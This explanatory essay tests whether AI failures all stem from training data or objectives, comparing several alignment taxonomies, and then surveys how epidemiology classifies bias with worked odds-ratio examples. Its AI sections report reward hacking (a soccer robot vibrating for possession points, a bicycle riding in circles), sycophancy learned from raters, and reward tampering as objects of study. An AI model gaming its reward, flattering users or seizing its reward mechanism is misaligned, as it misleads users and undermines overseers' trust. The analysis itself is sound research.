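# Training data and objective: is this a complete classification of how AI goes wrong?

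## The two-source account and four tests of a classification

Machine learning means building a computer program by fitting it to examples, or to rewards for good behaviour, instead of writing its rules by hand. Chatbots, image classifiers and the software of driverless cars are all built this way. Such systems go wrong in many ways. For example, an image classifier misses a cow because the cow is standing on sand, a chatbot flatters its user, or a robot collects points without playing the game. The shortest list of causes in wide use has two entries, bad data and a bad objective. The objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers.

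The strong form of this view, the two-source account, is that every failure of a trained AI system comes from its training data or its objective. Few people state it that baldly, but several come close, and they draw the line between the two causes in different places. Seeing where they draw it requires a rough picture of training.

### How a model is trained

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the current wave of work on neural networks in 2012, had roughly 60 million weights, and the later language model GPT-3 had 175 billion. Training is a search for good values for these weights. Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*, described the search in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2021), episode *#92* of the 80,000 Hours podcast. In supervised learning, the developers show the network examples,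 such as photographs, and compare each output with the answer they wanted. Backpropagation, an application of the chain rule of calculus, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that brings the output closer to that answer. After enough examples, the network usually handles new photographs well too. Reinforcement learning does not provide an answer for each input. The system takes actions that affect the inputs it receives next, and a reward may arrive only after a long series of actions, so the learning method has to determine which of them led to the reward.

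Both procedures fit one formula. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, start from the standard problem of learning theory, which is to pick from a family of possible models H the model h that makes this average as small as possible:

E[ℓ(h, x)], with x drawn from D

D is the distribution the examples x come from, and ℓ is the loss, a number that measures how badly h does on x. For a language model learning to predict text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual text. For reinforcement learning, it is the negative of the expected reward. Nobody has access to the whole of D, only to a finite sample.

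The examples are the sample from D, and the objective is the loss or the reward. The learning method is everything else that determines which h the search finds, namely the family H, the rule for adjusting the weights, and the seed. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Every learning method has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Often an evaluator, which is a person or program, also judges the outputs, either to supply rewards during training or to test the finished system.

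Use comes last, and it is not fully separate from training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research on general-purpose AI, describes six stages of development. Developers collect and clean the data, pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, and refine it in post-training with narrower datasets or with rewards. They then combine it with filters, tools and an interface, release it, and keep updating it based on what users do. Data and objectives enter at several of these stages. A hand-written filter that lets a harmful request through is neither data nor an objective, but it is part of the system that fails.

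### Versions of the account

Christian gives the plainest version of the two-source account. Marr (2022), in *The Dangers Of Not Aligning Artificial Intelligence With Human Values*, reports a conversation about the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. There Christian describes the way real systems go wrong as "a function of two things": the quality of the training data, meaning whether they represent reality, and, in Marr's paraphrase, our ability to define mathematically what the system should do. In *AI Alignment with Brian Christian of 'The Alignment Problem'*, an episode of the technology podcast The {Closed} Session, Christian called the two things training data and objective function. Christian offered this only as a useful way of thinking, and it would be unfair to hold an interview remark to the standard of a theorem, but read literally, it rules out any third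 source of failure.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua formalize the pair. They define the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective, which is what people want, and the proxy that stands in for it during learning. A proxy consists of a loss function and a data distribution, and either can be wrong. A detector that learned from photographs of cows in grassy fields may rely on the grass and fail on sand, though nothing is wrong with its loss. A driving model that imitates human drivers may learn to roll through stop signs, because its loss rewards imitation, which is the wrong objective. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add that such failures can persist even without estimation error (from having only a finite sample) or optimization error (from a search that stops short of the best model). This matters for the strong claim because the two errors they set aside to isolate the proxy are further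 ways a system can fall short.

Google DeepMind also gives two sources, but divides them differently from the data-or-objective account. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write that misalignment, roughly an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developers' intent, has "two possible sources". In specification gaming, the reward function or the training data give the system incentives that its designers did not want. In goal misgeneralization, the system learns an unintended goal that is consistent with the training data but leads to undesired behaviour in new situations. Earlier in the paper, they also divide the reasons for misaligned behaviour into incorrect training inputs and flawed cognition from other causes, such as inductive biases. Training data and reward function are both training inputs, so the data-or-objective account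 divides the first category in two and omits the second.

Other sources use a pair much like DeepMind's. A box in the *International AI Safety Report* lists goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation as ways misalignment can arise, though Bengio and colleagues do not present the list as complete. Their misspecification includes a goal that a user gives to a finished model, and such a goal is part of neither the training data nor the training objective. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also raises two concerns about how AI agents might come to have the wrong goals, *reward mis-specification* and *goal misgeneralization*.

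Alignment researchers make nearly the same division with the older terms outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is the problem of writing a reward function that captures human preferences; inner alignment is the problem of getting a model trained on that function to act on those preferences. Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* offers several ways to make this distinction precise. In the simplest, when a system behaves competently but badly in a new environment, the failure is outer if the system would still score well on the original reward function, and inner if it would not. Another, which Ngo calls Framing 1.5, classifies failures by cause, with outer failures coming from incorrect training rewards and inner ones from inductive biases.

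Two cases show how far these versions agree. In the first, Astro Teller, who later ran Google X, gave a soccer robot trained by reinforcement learning a reward worth about a hundredth of a goal each time it took possession of the ball. As Christian tells it on The {Closed} Session, the system learned to stand near the ball and vibrate its paddle, taking possession about fifty times a second. The second case is the cow on sand. Applying each set of definitions to these cases gives the following results.

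| Version | The two headings | Soccer robot | Cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian, in Marr | quality of data; definition of the task | definition | data |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | data distribution; loss function | loss | distribution |
| Shah and colleagues, sources | specification gaming; goal misgeneralization | specification gaming | goal misgeneralization |
| Shah and colleagues, reasons | incorrect inputs; flawed cognition | incorrect inputs | either |
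| Ngo, Framing 1.5 | incorrect rewards; inductive biases | rewards | inductive biases |

Every version of the account attributes the robot's failure to the objective, but they classify the cow example differently. Ngo's division places the fault in how the network generalized, because every photograph in the training set was correctly labeled. Christian's places it in the photographs missing from the set. DeepMind's term "goal" fits a classifier awkwardly, but "find the grass" can serve as the goal here. The versions therefore agree that the objective is one source of failure and disagree about the other, which some take to be the data and others whatever the learning method does with the data.

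Two documents that appeared within months of each other use almost the same pair of terms but put an ambiguous goal in opposite categories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) counts a goal that is "under-specified", and so open to several interpretations, as goal misspecification. For Shah and colleagues, an incorrect specification leads to specification gaming, while an underspecified one leads to goal misgeneralization.

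### What counts as a source

Much of this disagreement comes from leaving "source" undefined. A workable definition is that a source of a failure is something whose change alone would have prevented the failure. Ngo similarly proposes measuring how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. The failure is clearly outer if correcting a few data points would have prevented it, and clearly inner if a strong inductive bias would have led to it under almost any rewards.

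The definition needs a limit on which changes count. For any bad output, someone could have added that input to the training data with the right answer, or added a term to the loss that penalizes that output. If such changes count, data and objective are both sources of nearly every failure, and the two-source account is true but uninformative. The sensible limit is to count only changes that developers could have made without already knowing about the failure. This limit shifts as techniques improve. Ngo notes that rewards currently depend only on what a system does, but might one day also depend on its internal activations, in which case more failures would count as failures of the reward. Ngo regards this as a merit because it turns obscure failures into ones that developers can understand and fix.

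Sometimes no single change is enough. Suppose a car's training data contain no hazards and its loss ignores collisions. The car would learn to avoid collisions only if the data included hazards and the loss penalized collisions, so fixing one fault alone would not help. On the strict definition, neither fault is a source. We have to refer instead to the smallest set of changes that would have prevented the accident, which here includes both.

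### Four tests

Other fields also classify errors. Epidemiologists, for instance, divide theirs into confounding (misleading common causes), selection bias (a skewed choice of cases) and information bias (faulty measurement). Four tests seem fair for any such scheme: coverage (whether every failure fits some category), exclusiveness (whether each failure fits only one), agreement (whether different people, given the same facts, classify a failure alike) and remedy (whether the category points to a way to fix the failure).

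A classification can gain coverage by defining its subject narrowly. Shah and colleagues count behaviour as misaligned only when it has an intrinsic reason, meaning a factor present in the system or its training process. This definition excludes causes in the deployment setting, which is why they are absent from the "two possible sources". If a system jokes about death to someone and has no information that the person is at a funeral, Shah and colleagues call the harm a mistake, because the reason for it lies in the surroundings. A system would make a mistake in the same sense if it lacked information that doctors had passed on by word of mouth and never entered in the digital records. Harms that build up over a long time from the interaction of many people, organizations and AI systems are classed as structural risks.

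Drawing the line there makes sense because, if misalignment is a property of the model, examining the model is enough to find it, at least for specific inputs. But the claim of "two possible sources" does not extend to AI failures in general, and the boundary is not strict even within misalignment. Shah and colleagues observe that a model's goals may generalize differently depending on the context of deployment. Ngo's categories of outer and inner misalignment also leave out plain incompetence in a new environment and reward tampering, in which a system gains control of the mechanism that issues its rewards. Ngo puts tampering in a third category because neither of the existing two seems right.

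It is harder to show that the categories are mutually exclusive. Shah and colleagues warn that incorrect inputs and flawed cognition "may not be clearly separable", and their own examples support this, since four of the five scenarios list a reason under each heading. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, the incorrect input is that raters rewarded answers matching their views, and the flawed cognition is some part of the model that infers what the user would like to hear. These look like earlier and later steps in one causal chain rather than rival causes. Ngo concedes the general point that rewards and inductive biases contribute to every action a system takes.

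Data and objective are also hard to separate, and here the difficulty is mathematical. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua compare two driving models, A and B. A predicts human steering on wide, empty roads a little better, while B does better when a rare hazard appears. Suppose that hazards make up one scene in 10,000, that A's loss is lower by 0.001 in each ordinary scene, and that A gives only a 50 per cent probability to steering round an obstacle where B is nearly certain. With a logarithmic loss, A's extra loss in a hazard scene is about 0.69. Averaged over all scenes, A's advantage is about 0.001 and its disadvantage about 0.00007, so A has the lower average loss although it is much more dangerous. One remedy is to multiply the loss in hazard scenes by 100, which raises A's average disadvantage to about 0.007 and puts B ahead. Another is to draw hazard scenes more often, at about one in 101.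 The two remedies rank all possible models identically. In general, weighting the loss by w(x) under a distribution D is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to using the unweighted loss under a distribution proportional to w(x)D(x). The results may differ with a finite sample and a particular learning method, but the formula does not determine whether the original fault lay in the data or in the objective, and by the counterfactual definition it lay in both.

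Agreement requires that people can tell the category from the facts. Ngo's simplest definition requires them to ask how the original reward function would score behaviour in an environment it wasn't written for. As Ngo acknowledges, there may be many reasonable ways to extend that function to a very different environment. Two careful people may choose different ones. People would probably also disagree about the first scenario on DeepMind's list, in which software disproportionately rejects loan applications from minority groups. DeepMind attributes this only to flawed cognition, in which some part of the model alters its assessment according to the applicant's group. Anyone using Christian's pair would look first at the lending records the software learned from.

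A classification can pass the test of remedy while failing other tests. Shah and colleagues sort AI risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, grouping risks that call for similar countermeasures. They say these areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, so the scheme fails the tests of coverage and exclusiveness, but it may still be a good guide to choosing countermeasures.

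### Preference labels are data and define the objective

One case troubles the data-or-objective account from the start, because it arises in the ordinary training of chatbots. Developers cannot write down a formula for a good answer, so they have people compare answers. Christian explains the procedure on The {Closed} Session. Contract workers see two outputs and say which they like better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each output a score, much as chess ratings predict who will win a game. In the usual form, the predicted probability that a worker prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores r:

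P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

After tens of thousands of comparisons, the reward model predicts the workers' preferences fairly reliably. The developers then retrain the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

If the workers favour answers that flatter them, the chatbot learns to flatter. Correcting only their labels would have prevented this, so the labels are a source of the failure, but they count as both bad data and a bad objective. They are bad data for the reward model, although there is nothing wrong with its objective of predicting what the workers will choose. They also give the chatbot a bad objective, even though the prompts it practises on may be fine.

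A defender can reply that the category applies to a training run, not a system, so the run that produced the reward model had bad data and the run that produced the chatbot had a bad objective. This is coherent, but the question "data or objective?" then has no answer until somebody specifies the run, and people will agree less often when they leave that out. The reply also doesn't settle the case in which the labels contain no mistakes. Christian recalls that early OpenAI papers on the method disclosed that most of the labellers were men aged 25 to 34 from Bangladesh and the Philippines, and warned that their preferences might not be the reader's. Even if every label accurately records what the labeller preferred, one could call the fault an unrepresentative sample, which is a complaint about data, or the pursuit of the wrong people's preferences, which is a complaint about the objective.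 DeepMind's heading of incorrect inputs covers the whole case, but only because it does not try to separate data from reward.

### What speaks for a list of two

The two-source account still has attractions. It is easy to remember and apply, and both of its entries name something developers can change. They can collect different photographs or rewrite a reward. Christian told Wiblin and Harris about a group of Danish researchers whose virtual bicycle earned points for progress towards a destination. It learned to ride in fast circles, collecting points on the half of each lap that led the right way. Calling this a bad objective suggests a repair, which is to subtract points when the bicycle heads away from the destination, though Christian agreed that such repairs tend to uncover the next loophole. Calling a failure "flawed cognition" doesn't suggest such a definite repair. Developers influence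 inductive bias when they choose an architecture or a training procedure, but they can't directly replace one bias with another.

Not every pair has this advantage. Alex Turner has attacked outer and inner alignment as a guide to action. The terms suggest a plan of capturing what people want very accurately in a loss function, training on it, and getting the AI to care only about that objective. According to the summary in CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023), Turner argues that each step contains an unnecessary assumption or a serious but avoidable difficulty.

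Loss and data distribution have been more useful as a starting point for remedies. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose replacing the single proxy with many, each consisting of a loss, a distribution and a threshold for acceptable performance. They would hold some of these proxies back from training as a test. A driving model might have to meet one threshold for imitating people on ordinary roads and another for avoiding collisions in a set of hazardous scenes. Once it meets the first, further improvement in imitation doesn't count and cannot make up for hitting an obstacle. If the model also meets the thresholds for the held-back proxies, that is evidence that it has learned more than the criteria it was trained on. But this evidence covers only the kinds of proxy that someone thought to include, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose a set that faithfully captures what people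 intend.

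## How epidemiology classifies bias

Epidemiologists study the causes of disease in populations, usually without experiments, because they cannot, for example, make people smoke. Instead, they compare people who have had some exposure with people who have not. These comparisons can mislead in many ways, which epidemiologists have spent half a century classifying. They began with long lists and more or less settled on three categories of error, so their experience is a useful comparison for the two-source account.

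A cohort study follows exposed and unexposed people and counts who falls ill. A case-control study starts with people who already have the disease (cases) and people who don't (controls), and looks back to see who was exposed. Either design yields four counts: exposed and ill (a), exposed and well (b), unexposed and ill (c), and unexposed and well (d). The odds ratio is ad/bc. A value of 1 means that exposure and disease are unrelated in the data. A value above 1 means that disease is more common among the exposed, and a value below 1 means that it is less common.

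### From catalogues to families

In the 1970s epidemiologists argued about how far they could trust case-control studies. One result was Sackett's *Bias in Analytic Research* (1979), which catalogues 56 biases by the stage of research at which each arises, from reading the literature to interpreting the results. Of these, 35 arise in choosing the sample or in measuring exposures and outcomes. In "centripetal bias", for example, a famous clinic attracts unusual patients. In "obsequiousness bias", subjects give the answers they think the investigator wants. In "unmasking bias", a drug causes a symptom such as bleeding, which prompts a search for cancer, and the drug is wrongly suspected of causing the cancer.

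Sackett's catalogue is a very good checklist, but its categories are not mutually exclusive. Doctors may look harder for a disease in patients they know were exposed to a suspected cause. The catalogue lists this "diagnostic suspicion bias" under sampling, while a table in the same paper lists it under measurement. The catalogue also includes a "wrong sample size bias", which does not fit Sackett's definition of bias as a process that tends to make results differ systematically from the truth. A study that is merely too small can err in either direction.

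A bias's name can also make it seem less general than it is. Joseph Berkson pointed out in 1946 that two diseases with no connection in the population may be associated among hospital patients, if both diseases affect who gets admitted. Nobody demonstrated this with real data for about thirty years. Sackett reports the results, which came from household interviews covering 2,784 people. Respiratory disease and disease of the bones and organs of movement were almost unrelated in the whole group, with an odds ratio of 1.06. Among the 257 people who had been in hospital in the previous six months, the odds ratio was 4.06. For another pair, fatigue and allergic or metabolic disease, it was 1.89 in the whole group and 0.37 among those who had been in hospital. Only five hospitalized people had both conditions in the first pair, and only one in the second, so the second result could easily be chance.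 Sackett calls the problem "admission rate bias", but it can also happen outside hospitals, wherever two conditions both affect who gets counted.

The lists of biases kept growing. For *Science mapping analysis characterizes 235 biases in biomedical research* (2010), Chavalarias and Ioannidis searched more than 17 million PubMed records from 1958 to 2008 for 235 bias terms. Only 40 of the terms appeared in the titles or abstracts of more than 100 articles. Confounding and selection bias were among the terms that became more common over time.

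Those two terms belong to a shorter scheme that developed alongside the catalogues. In *History of bias*, Vineis traces it to textbooks of the 1980s. In 1985, Miettinen took the randomized trial as the model and asked what made it trustworthy. Randomization makes the groups comparable, blinding makes the information about them comparable, and a placebo makes the effects comparable. Miettinen then classified biases by the predominant kind of design error, under the headings of comparison, selection and information. Textbooks by Rothman and by Kleinbaum and colleagues used confounding, selection bias and information bias, the version that has lasted. Even so, Kopec and Esdaile (1990) complained in *Bias in case-control studies* that no consistent terminology had emerged.

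Epidemiologists still use lists of specific biases alongside the broader families. *Catalogue of Bias* (Heneghan, 2025) describes a group from the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine meeting to update a catalogue that descends from Sackett's. The lists help because someone planning a study needs to know that patients forget things and that volunteers tend to be healthy, and the heading "information bias" is too abstract to bring either to mind.

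### Bias is a departure from a stated quantity

All three families exclude random error. The usual reason, given in the International Agency for Research on Cancer's *Causal diagrams to evaluate sources of bias*, is that random error tends to shrink as a study gets larger, while systematic error does not. For example, a survey of ten million people that uses a misleading questionnaire gives an answer that is very precise but wrong.

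An answer can only be wrong relative to some question. Vineis illustrates this with the history of the metre, which the French revolutionaries meant to be a fixed fraction of the earth's meridian. The platinum standard in the National Archives turned out not to match that fraction, so it was biased. Comparisons of other metres with it also varied slightly, so they were imprecise. The authorities kept the platinum standard anyway, as an arbitrary definition of the metre. Its length stayed the same, but it was no longer biased, because the quantity it was supposed to match had changed.

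Definitions of bias in medicine often leave that quantity vague. Catalogue of Bias' *A word about evidence* compares fifteen of them, and nine refer to the truth or the true outcome. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, are more specific. Their first example is a patient called Zeus, who receives a heart transplant and dies within five days. If he would have lived without it, the transplant had a causal effect on his survival. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one patient, so epidemiologists usually try to estimate an average effect over a population. To state that effect, they have to specify the outcome, the two actions they are comparing, and the population.

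Let A be the exposure and Y the disease, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Write Y(1) for the outcome a person would have with the exposure and Y(0) for the outcome without it. The target is then the causal risk ratio:

Pr(Y(1) = 1) / Pr(Y(0) = 1)

This compares the same population under two conditions. The data, however, yield the associational risk ratio, which compares two different groups of people:

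Pr(Y = 1 | A = 1) / Pr(Y = 1 | A = 0)

In *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004) say that bias is present when these two ratios differ. They assume complete records on a very large population to rule out chance.

Two studies in Sackett's paper, both of exercise after a heart attack, show how far the ratios can differ. Among 130 survivors, those who took part in an exercise programme had far fewer second heart attacks than those who didn't (odds ratio 0.30). When investigators randomly assigned 753 survivors to endurance training or light recreation, the odds ratio was 1.28, a difference from 1 that chance could well explain. The likeliest explanation is that people who joined the programme were already in better health. Sackett calls this "membership bias" and lists it among the sampling biases, but notes that preventing it means matching or adjusting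 for confounding variables.

The definition doesn't cover every case. Hernán and Robins assume that one person's outcome does not depend on anyone else's exposure. With contagious diseases it often does, and then the effect of treating one person has no single value unless we specify who else is treated.

### Causal graphs

Once epidemiologists have fixed the target, they can ask what makes the observed association differ from it. Causal graphs have become their main tool for this. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first might directly cause the second. Omitting an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it rules out any direct effect. The arrows have no numbers attached, so a graph shows the structure of a bias but not its size.

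The usual kind of causal diagram is the directed acyclic graph, or DAG, in which no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point. A DAG can still represent causes that run both ways if each variable has a separate node for each time. For example, obesity makes physical activity harder, and inactivity contributes to obesity. Obesity this year can therefore have an arrow to activity next year, which can have an arrow to obesity the year after. There is no loop because no arrow points backwards in time.

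A path is any chain of connected arrows, whichever way they point. IARC uses red meat and colorectal cancer to illustrate the three basic kinds:

- Chain: red meat → body mass index → cancer. This is one way in which red meat might cause cancer, so it is part of the effect that the investigators want to measure.
- Fork: red meat ← family history → cancer. People with a family history of the disease may eat less red meat, and they also have a higher risk. The path creates an association even if meat is harmless.
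- Collider: red meat → hospitalization ← cancer. Two arrows meet at hospitalization, and this path creates no association as long as the investigators leave hospitalization alone.

The rules change when investigators condition on the middle variable, which means holding it fixed, either by studying only people with one value of it or by adjusting for it in the analysis. Conditioning on family history blocks the fork, and conditioning on body mass index blocks the chain, which removes part of the real effect. But conditioning on hospitalization opens the collider path and creates a new association. So the old advice to adjust for every available variable is wrong. Investigators also can't tell from the data alone which variables are safe to adjust for, because body mass index and family history may both be correlated with diet and with cancer. They need to know, or assume, which variables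 cause which.

### Common causes and common effects

Hernán and colleagues classify biases by these structures. Leaving chance aside, the two variables A and Y can be associated because one causes the other, because they share a cause, or because the analysis conditions on something they both affect. Confounding is the name for the bias that a shared cause L produces:

A ← L → Y

People who carry matches get lung cancer more often, because smoking leads to both. Selection bias comes from conditioning on a common effect C, with brackets here to mark the conditioning:

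A → [C] ← Y

Looking only at cases where an effect occurred can create an association between its causes. Suppose that a gene variant and smoking both cause heart disease and are otherwise unrelated. Among heart patients, those without the variant are more likely to be smokers than those with it, because something other than the variant must have caused their disease. If these were the only two causes, every heart patient without the variant would be a smoker.

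For example, suppose that 10 per cent of 10,000 people have exposure A and 10 per cent have disease Y, independently of each other. Half of the people with A, Y or both enter a study, as do 5 per cent of everyone else.

| | Whole population | In the study |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and Y | 100 | 50 |
| A only | 900 | 450 |
| Y only | 900 | 450 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 405 |
| Odds ratio | 1 | 0.1 |

In the population, the odds ratio is 100 × 8,100 / (900 × 900), or 1. In the study, it is 50 × 405 / (450 × 450), or 0.1. Disease affects 10 per cent of the exposed people in the study and 53 per cent of the unexposed, so A appears strongly protective although it has no effect. Every count in the study is accurate, and a population a thousand times larger would give the same odds ratio.

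The arithmetic also shows when selection does no harm. The odds ratio in the study equals the true one multiplied by a factor made from the four chances of entering it:

(chance with both × chance with neither) / (chance with A only × chance with Y only)

Here the factor is 0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.1. If the study instead takes half of the people with the disease and 5 per cent of those without it, regardless of exposure, the factor becomes 1 and the bias vanishes. This is why a well-run case-control study can choose people by disease and still get the odds ratio right. The factor is also 1 if the chance of entry is 5 per cent with neither A nor Y, 10 per cent with only one of them and 20 per cent with both. A and Y then both affect entry, so the graph looks the same as in the original example, but the odds ratio is still correct. The graph shows that there will generally be a bias, but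 finding its size takes a calculation. Epidemiologists long thought biases of this type were weak. According to Society for Epidemiologic Research (2017), that view was challenged when researchers proposed that one such bias explained a reversed association that had puzzled specialists in births for decades.

In practice, the arrows into C often come from a cause of the exposure or a cause of the disease, rather than from the exposure or disease itself. In one of Hernán and colleagues' examples, a study of HIV patients tests whether a treatment prevents AIDS. Some treated patients drop out because of side effects or because of severe immune damage, which also leads to AIDS. Severe damage is therefore less common among the treated patients who remain than if no one had dropped out, so the treatment looks better than it is. Random assignment doesn't prevent this bias, because patients drop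 out after they are assigned.

The structural definitions also clear up an old dispute about the healthy worker effect, the lower death rate of people with jobs compared with the general public. In figures that Vineis takes from Monson, white steelworkers had 9.1 deaths per 1,000 a year, against 15.8 in the corresponding general population. Early papers called the effect a selection bias, since employers choose healthy people, while Monson insisted that it was confounding. Hernán and colleagues find that the name covers two structures, so both sides had a point and were partly talking about different studies. If a study compares steelworkers with everybody else, prior health is a common cause of getting the job and of dying, which produces confounding. If a study of whether a chemical harms workers includes only people still at work, it selects on a common effect of the chemical and of health,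 which produces selection bias.

### Graphs for measurement error

The 2004 classification assumed perfect measurement. *Causal Diagrams and Measurement Bias* (Hernán and Cole, 2009) dropped that assumption by giving each variable two nodes, one for the true value and one for the recorded value. If A is whether someone really takes statins, a type of cholesterol drug, then A* is what the medical record contains. Arrows lead into A* from A and from U_A, which represents everything else that affects the record, such as a clerk's error or a patient who never took the pills. The outcome is represented the same way, with Y, Y* and U_Y. Information bias, or measurement bias, is the difference between the association of A* with Y* and that of A with Y.

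Hernán and Cole then ask two things about the errors. Errors are dependent if those in A* and Y* share a cause. They are differential if the error in one variable depends on the true value of the other. The combinations give four types, here with statins as the exposure:

| | Nondifferential | Differential |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Clerks make random slips in electronic records of statin use and liver damage | The outcome is dementia, and patients with dementia misremember whether they took statins |
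| Dependent | One telephone interview covers both, and some people have poor memories | A combination of the two problems |

Differential error is the more dangerous kind. In the same example, all 10,000 people now enter the study, so there is no selection, but the investigators learn about A by asking. All the exposed people report their exposure correctly. Among the unexposed, 10 per cent of those with the disease wrongly report an exposure, perhaps because they have been searching their memories for an explanation, and none of the healthy people do. The 1,000 people with the disease now report 190 exposures instead of 100, while the 9,000 healthy people report the correct 900. The odds ratio is 190 × 8,100 / (810 × 900), or about 2.1, although A still has no effect. If the healthy unexposed people make the same mistake at the same rate, the healthy group reports 1,710 exposures and the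 odds ratio returns to 1.

In general, when the exposure has no effect, independent and nondifferential errors do not create an association. When there is a real effect, such errors often weaken the association, as many researchers expect. Hernán and Cole warn that they can also exaggerate a trend or even reverse it.

Real examples of differential error are easy to find. In a study that Sackett describes, Schull and Cobb asked people with rheumatoid arthritis and their unaffected siblings about their parents. Of those with the disease, 15 per cent said both parents had arthritis, compared with 8 per cent of the siblings. The two groups had the same parents, so the true family history cannot explain the gap.

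The graphs also move some old entries to new places. Sackett lists a result from the Framingham heart study under sampling. Men with high cholesterol at the start of the study had 2.4 times the odds of developing heart disease, but a case-control analysis that used cholesterol measured at the sixth examination gave only 1.16. The investigators saw a similar pattern when they looked only at men who survived to that examination, which counts against early deaths among the worst cases as the explanation. They suggested that patients had become more careful about their diet after falling ill. If so, the disease changed the later cholesterol reading, and the bias belongs under measurement. Hernán and Cole give an example with the same structure, in which blood lipids are measured after a cancer has altered them.

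### How structure guides the remedy

Investigators who know the structure of a bias have a fair idea of how to address it. They can address confounding by assigning exposures at random or comparing people who share the same value of the common cause. For differential measurement, Sackett recommended interviewing people before their diagnosis, hiding the diagnosis from interviewers, and using records that don't depend on anyone's memory. He judged measurement biases easier to prevent than sampling biases, whose remedy could mean giving up the case-control design and its savings.

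Weighting can sometimes correct selection bias. Each person in the analysis gets a weight equal to one divided by their chance of being included, so that they also represent similar people who are missing. In the 10,000-person example, everyone with A or Y gets a weight of 2 and everyone else a weight of 20. This turns the study's 50, 450, 450 and 405 back into 100, 900, 900 and 8,100, and the odds ratio is 1. In that example the chances of inclusion were known. In a real study, investigators have to estimate them from what they recorded, and they can never be sure that they recorded everything that affected both selection and the disease. The method also fails if some group had no chance of inclusion, because the analysis then contains nobody from that group to weight.

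The best case for distinguishing the structures comes from treatments that continue over time, because there the standard remedy for one bias creates another. Doctors treating HIV look at a patient's CD4 count, a measure of the immune system, before deciding on the next round of treatment. A low count also indicates hidden immune damage that will affect the final result. So the count confounds the later treatment, and the investigators ought to adjust for it. But earlier treatment has already raised the count, which makes it a common effect of that treatment and the hidden damage:

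earlier treatment → [CD4 count] ← immune damage → final result

Comparing only patients with the same count removes confounding from estimates of later treatment's effect but introduces selection bias into estimates of earlier treatment's effect. Someone who knew only that the count was a "confounder" would introduce this bias. Hernán and colleagues recommend weighting each patient by the inverse of the probability, given their history, of the treatment they received. This balances the groups without holding the count fixed.

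The distinction between confounding and selection bias doesn't always matter so much, as an example from Hernán and colleagues shows. They imagine a study of exercise and heart disease among firefighters. A taste for physical activity leads people both to exercise and to join the fire service. Parents' social position also affects who joins, and it affects heart disease through childhood diet. Exercise and heart disease share no cause, so the bias comes from selection. But the investigators can remove it by comparing firefighters whose parents had the same social position, just as they would if that position were a confounder, and many epidemiologists call it one. Knowing the causal structure still helps in planning the study, because it shows that the investigators should record parents' social position for firefighters, which they would not need to do in a study of the general public.

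### Where epidemiologists disagree

The terminology is still unsettled. On a page for the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, Hernán notes that economists use "selection bias" for what epidemiologists call confounding. The Society for Epidemiologic Research points out that the third edition of *Modern Epidemiology*, a leading textbook, distinguishes the two less sharply than the 2004 paper does. In the CD4 example, the bias is called selection even though nobody is left out of the analysis, and some epidemiologists would rather call it overadjustment. These disagreements are mostly about labels, and anyone who draws the graph can identify which structure is present without deciding what to call it.

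A more serious problem is that selection can distort a result without any common effect. Hernán points out in *Selection Bias Without Colliders* (2017) that conditioning on a factor that affects the disease and is independent of the exposure can cause bias, provided that the exposure has an effect. Suppose that half of a population is frail. Exposure raises the risk of disease from 10 to 30 per cent among robust people and from 50 to 70 per cent among frail people. In the whole population the risk rises from 30 to 50 per cent, a ratio of 1.67. If all the frail people drop out, whatever their exposure, the remaining data give a ratio of 3. Exposure did not affect who left, so there is no collider. The difference in risk is 20 percentage points in both the population and the study, so whether the study is biased depends on whether the investigators set out to estimate a ratio or a difference.

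Kenah (2020), in *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias*, offers a definition meant to cover both kinds. In simplified form, there is no selection bias if at least one of two conditions holds:

- Among people with the same exposure, entry into the study is independent of the outcome they would have under that exposure.
- Among people with the same disease status, entry is independent of exposure.

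Investigators may apply either condition within groups that share certain measured characteristics, as long as those characteristics are also enough to control confounding. The 10,000-person study fails both conditions because unexposed people entered more often if they were ill, and healthy people entered more often if they were exposed. A study that selects by disease alone passes the second condition. The study that lost its frail members fails unless the investigators measured frailty. Kenah proves that the definition covers every selection bias under the 2004 approach and every one under the traditional definition, in which selection bias is a difference between the association in the study and the association in the eligible population. The drawback is that the definition no longer depends on the chosen measure, so the loss of frail people counts as a bias even for someone who wanted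 only the difference in risk, which the study estimated correctly.

Others have suggested keeping the single name "selection bias" but dividing it into two types. Type 1 comes from restricting a study to certain values of a common effect, and type 2 comes from restricting it by a factor that changes the size of the exposure's effect. In *The evolution of selection bias in the recent epidemiologic literature*, Lu, Howe and colleagues (2025) describe the concept as continually changing and welcome new graphical rules from Mathur and Shpitser for studies in which the treatment itself affects who is in the sample.

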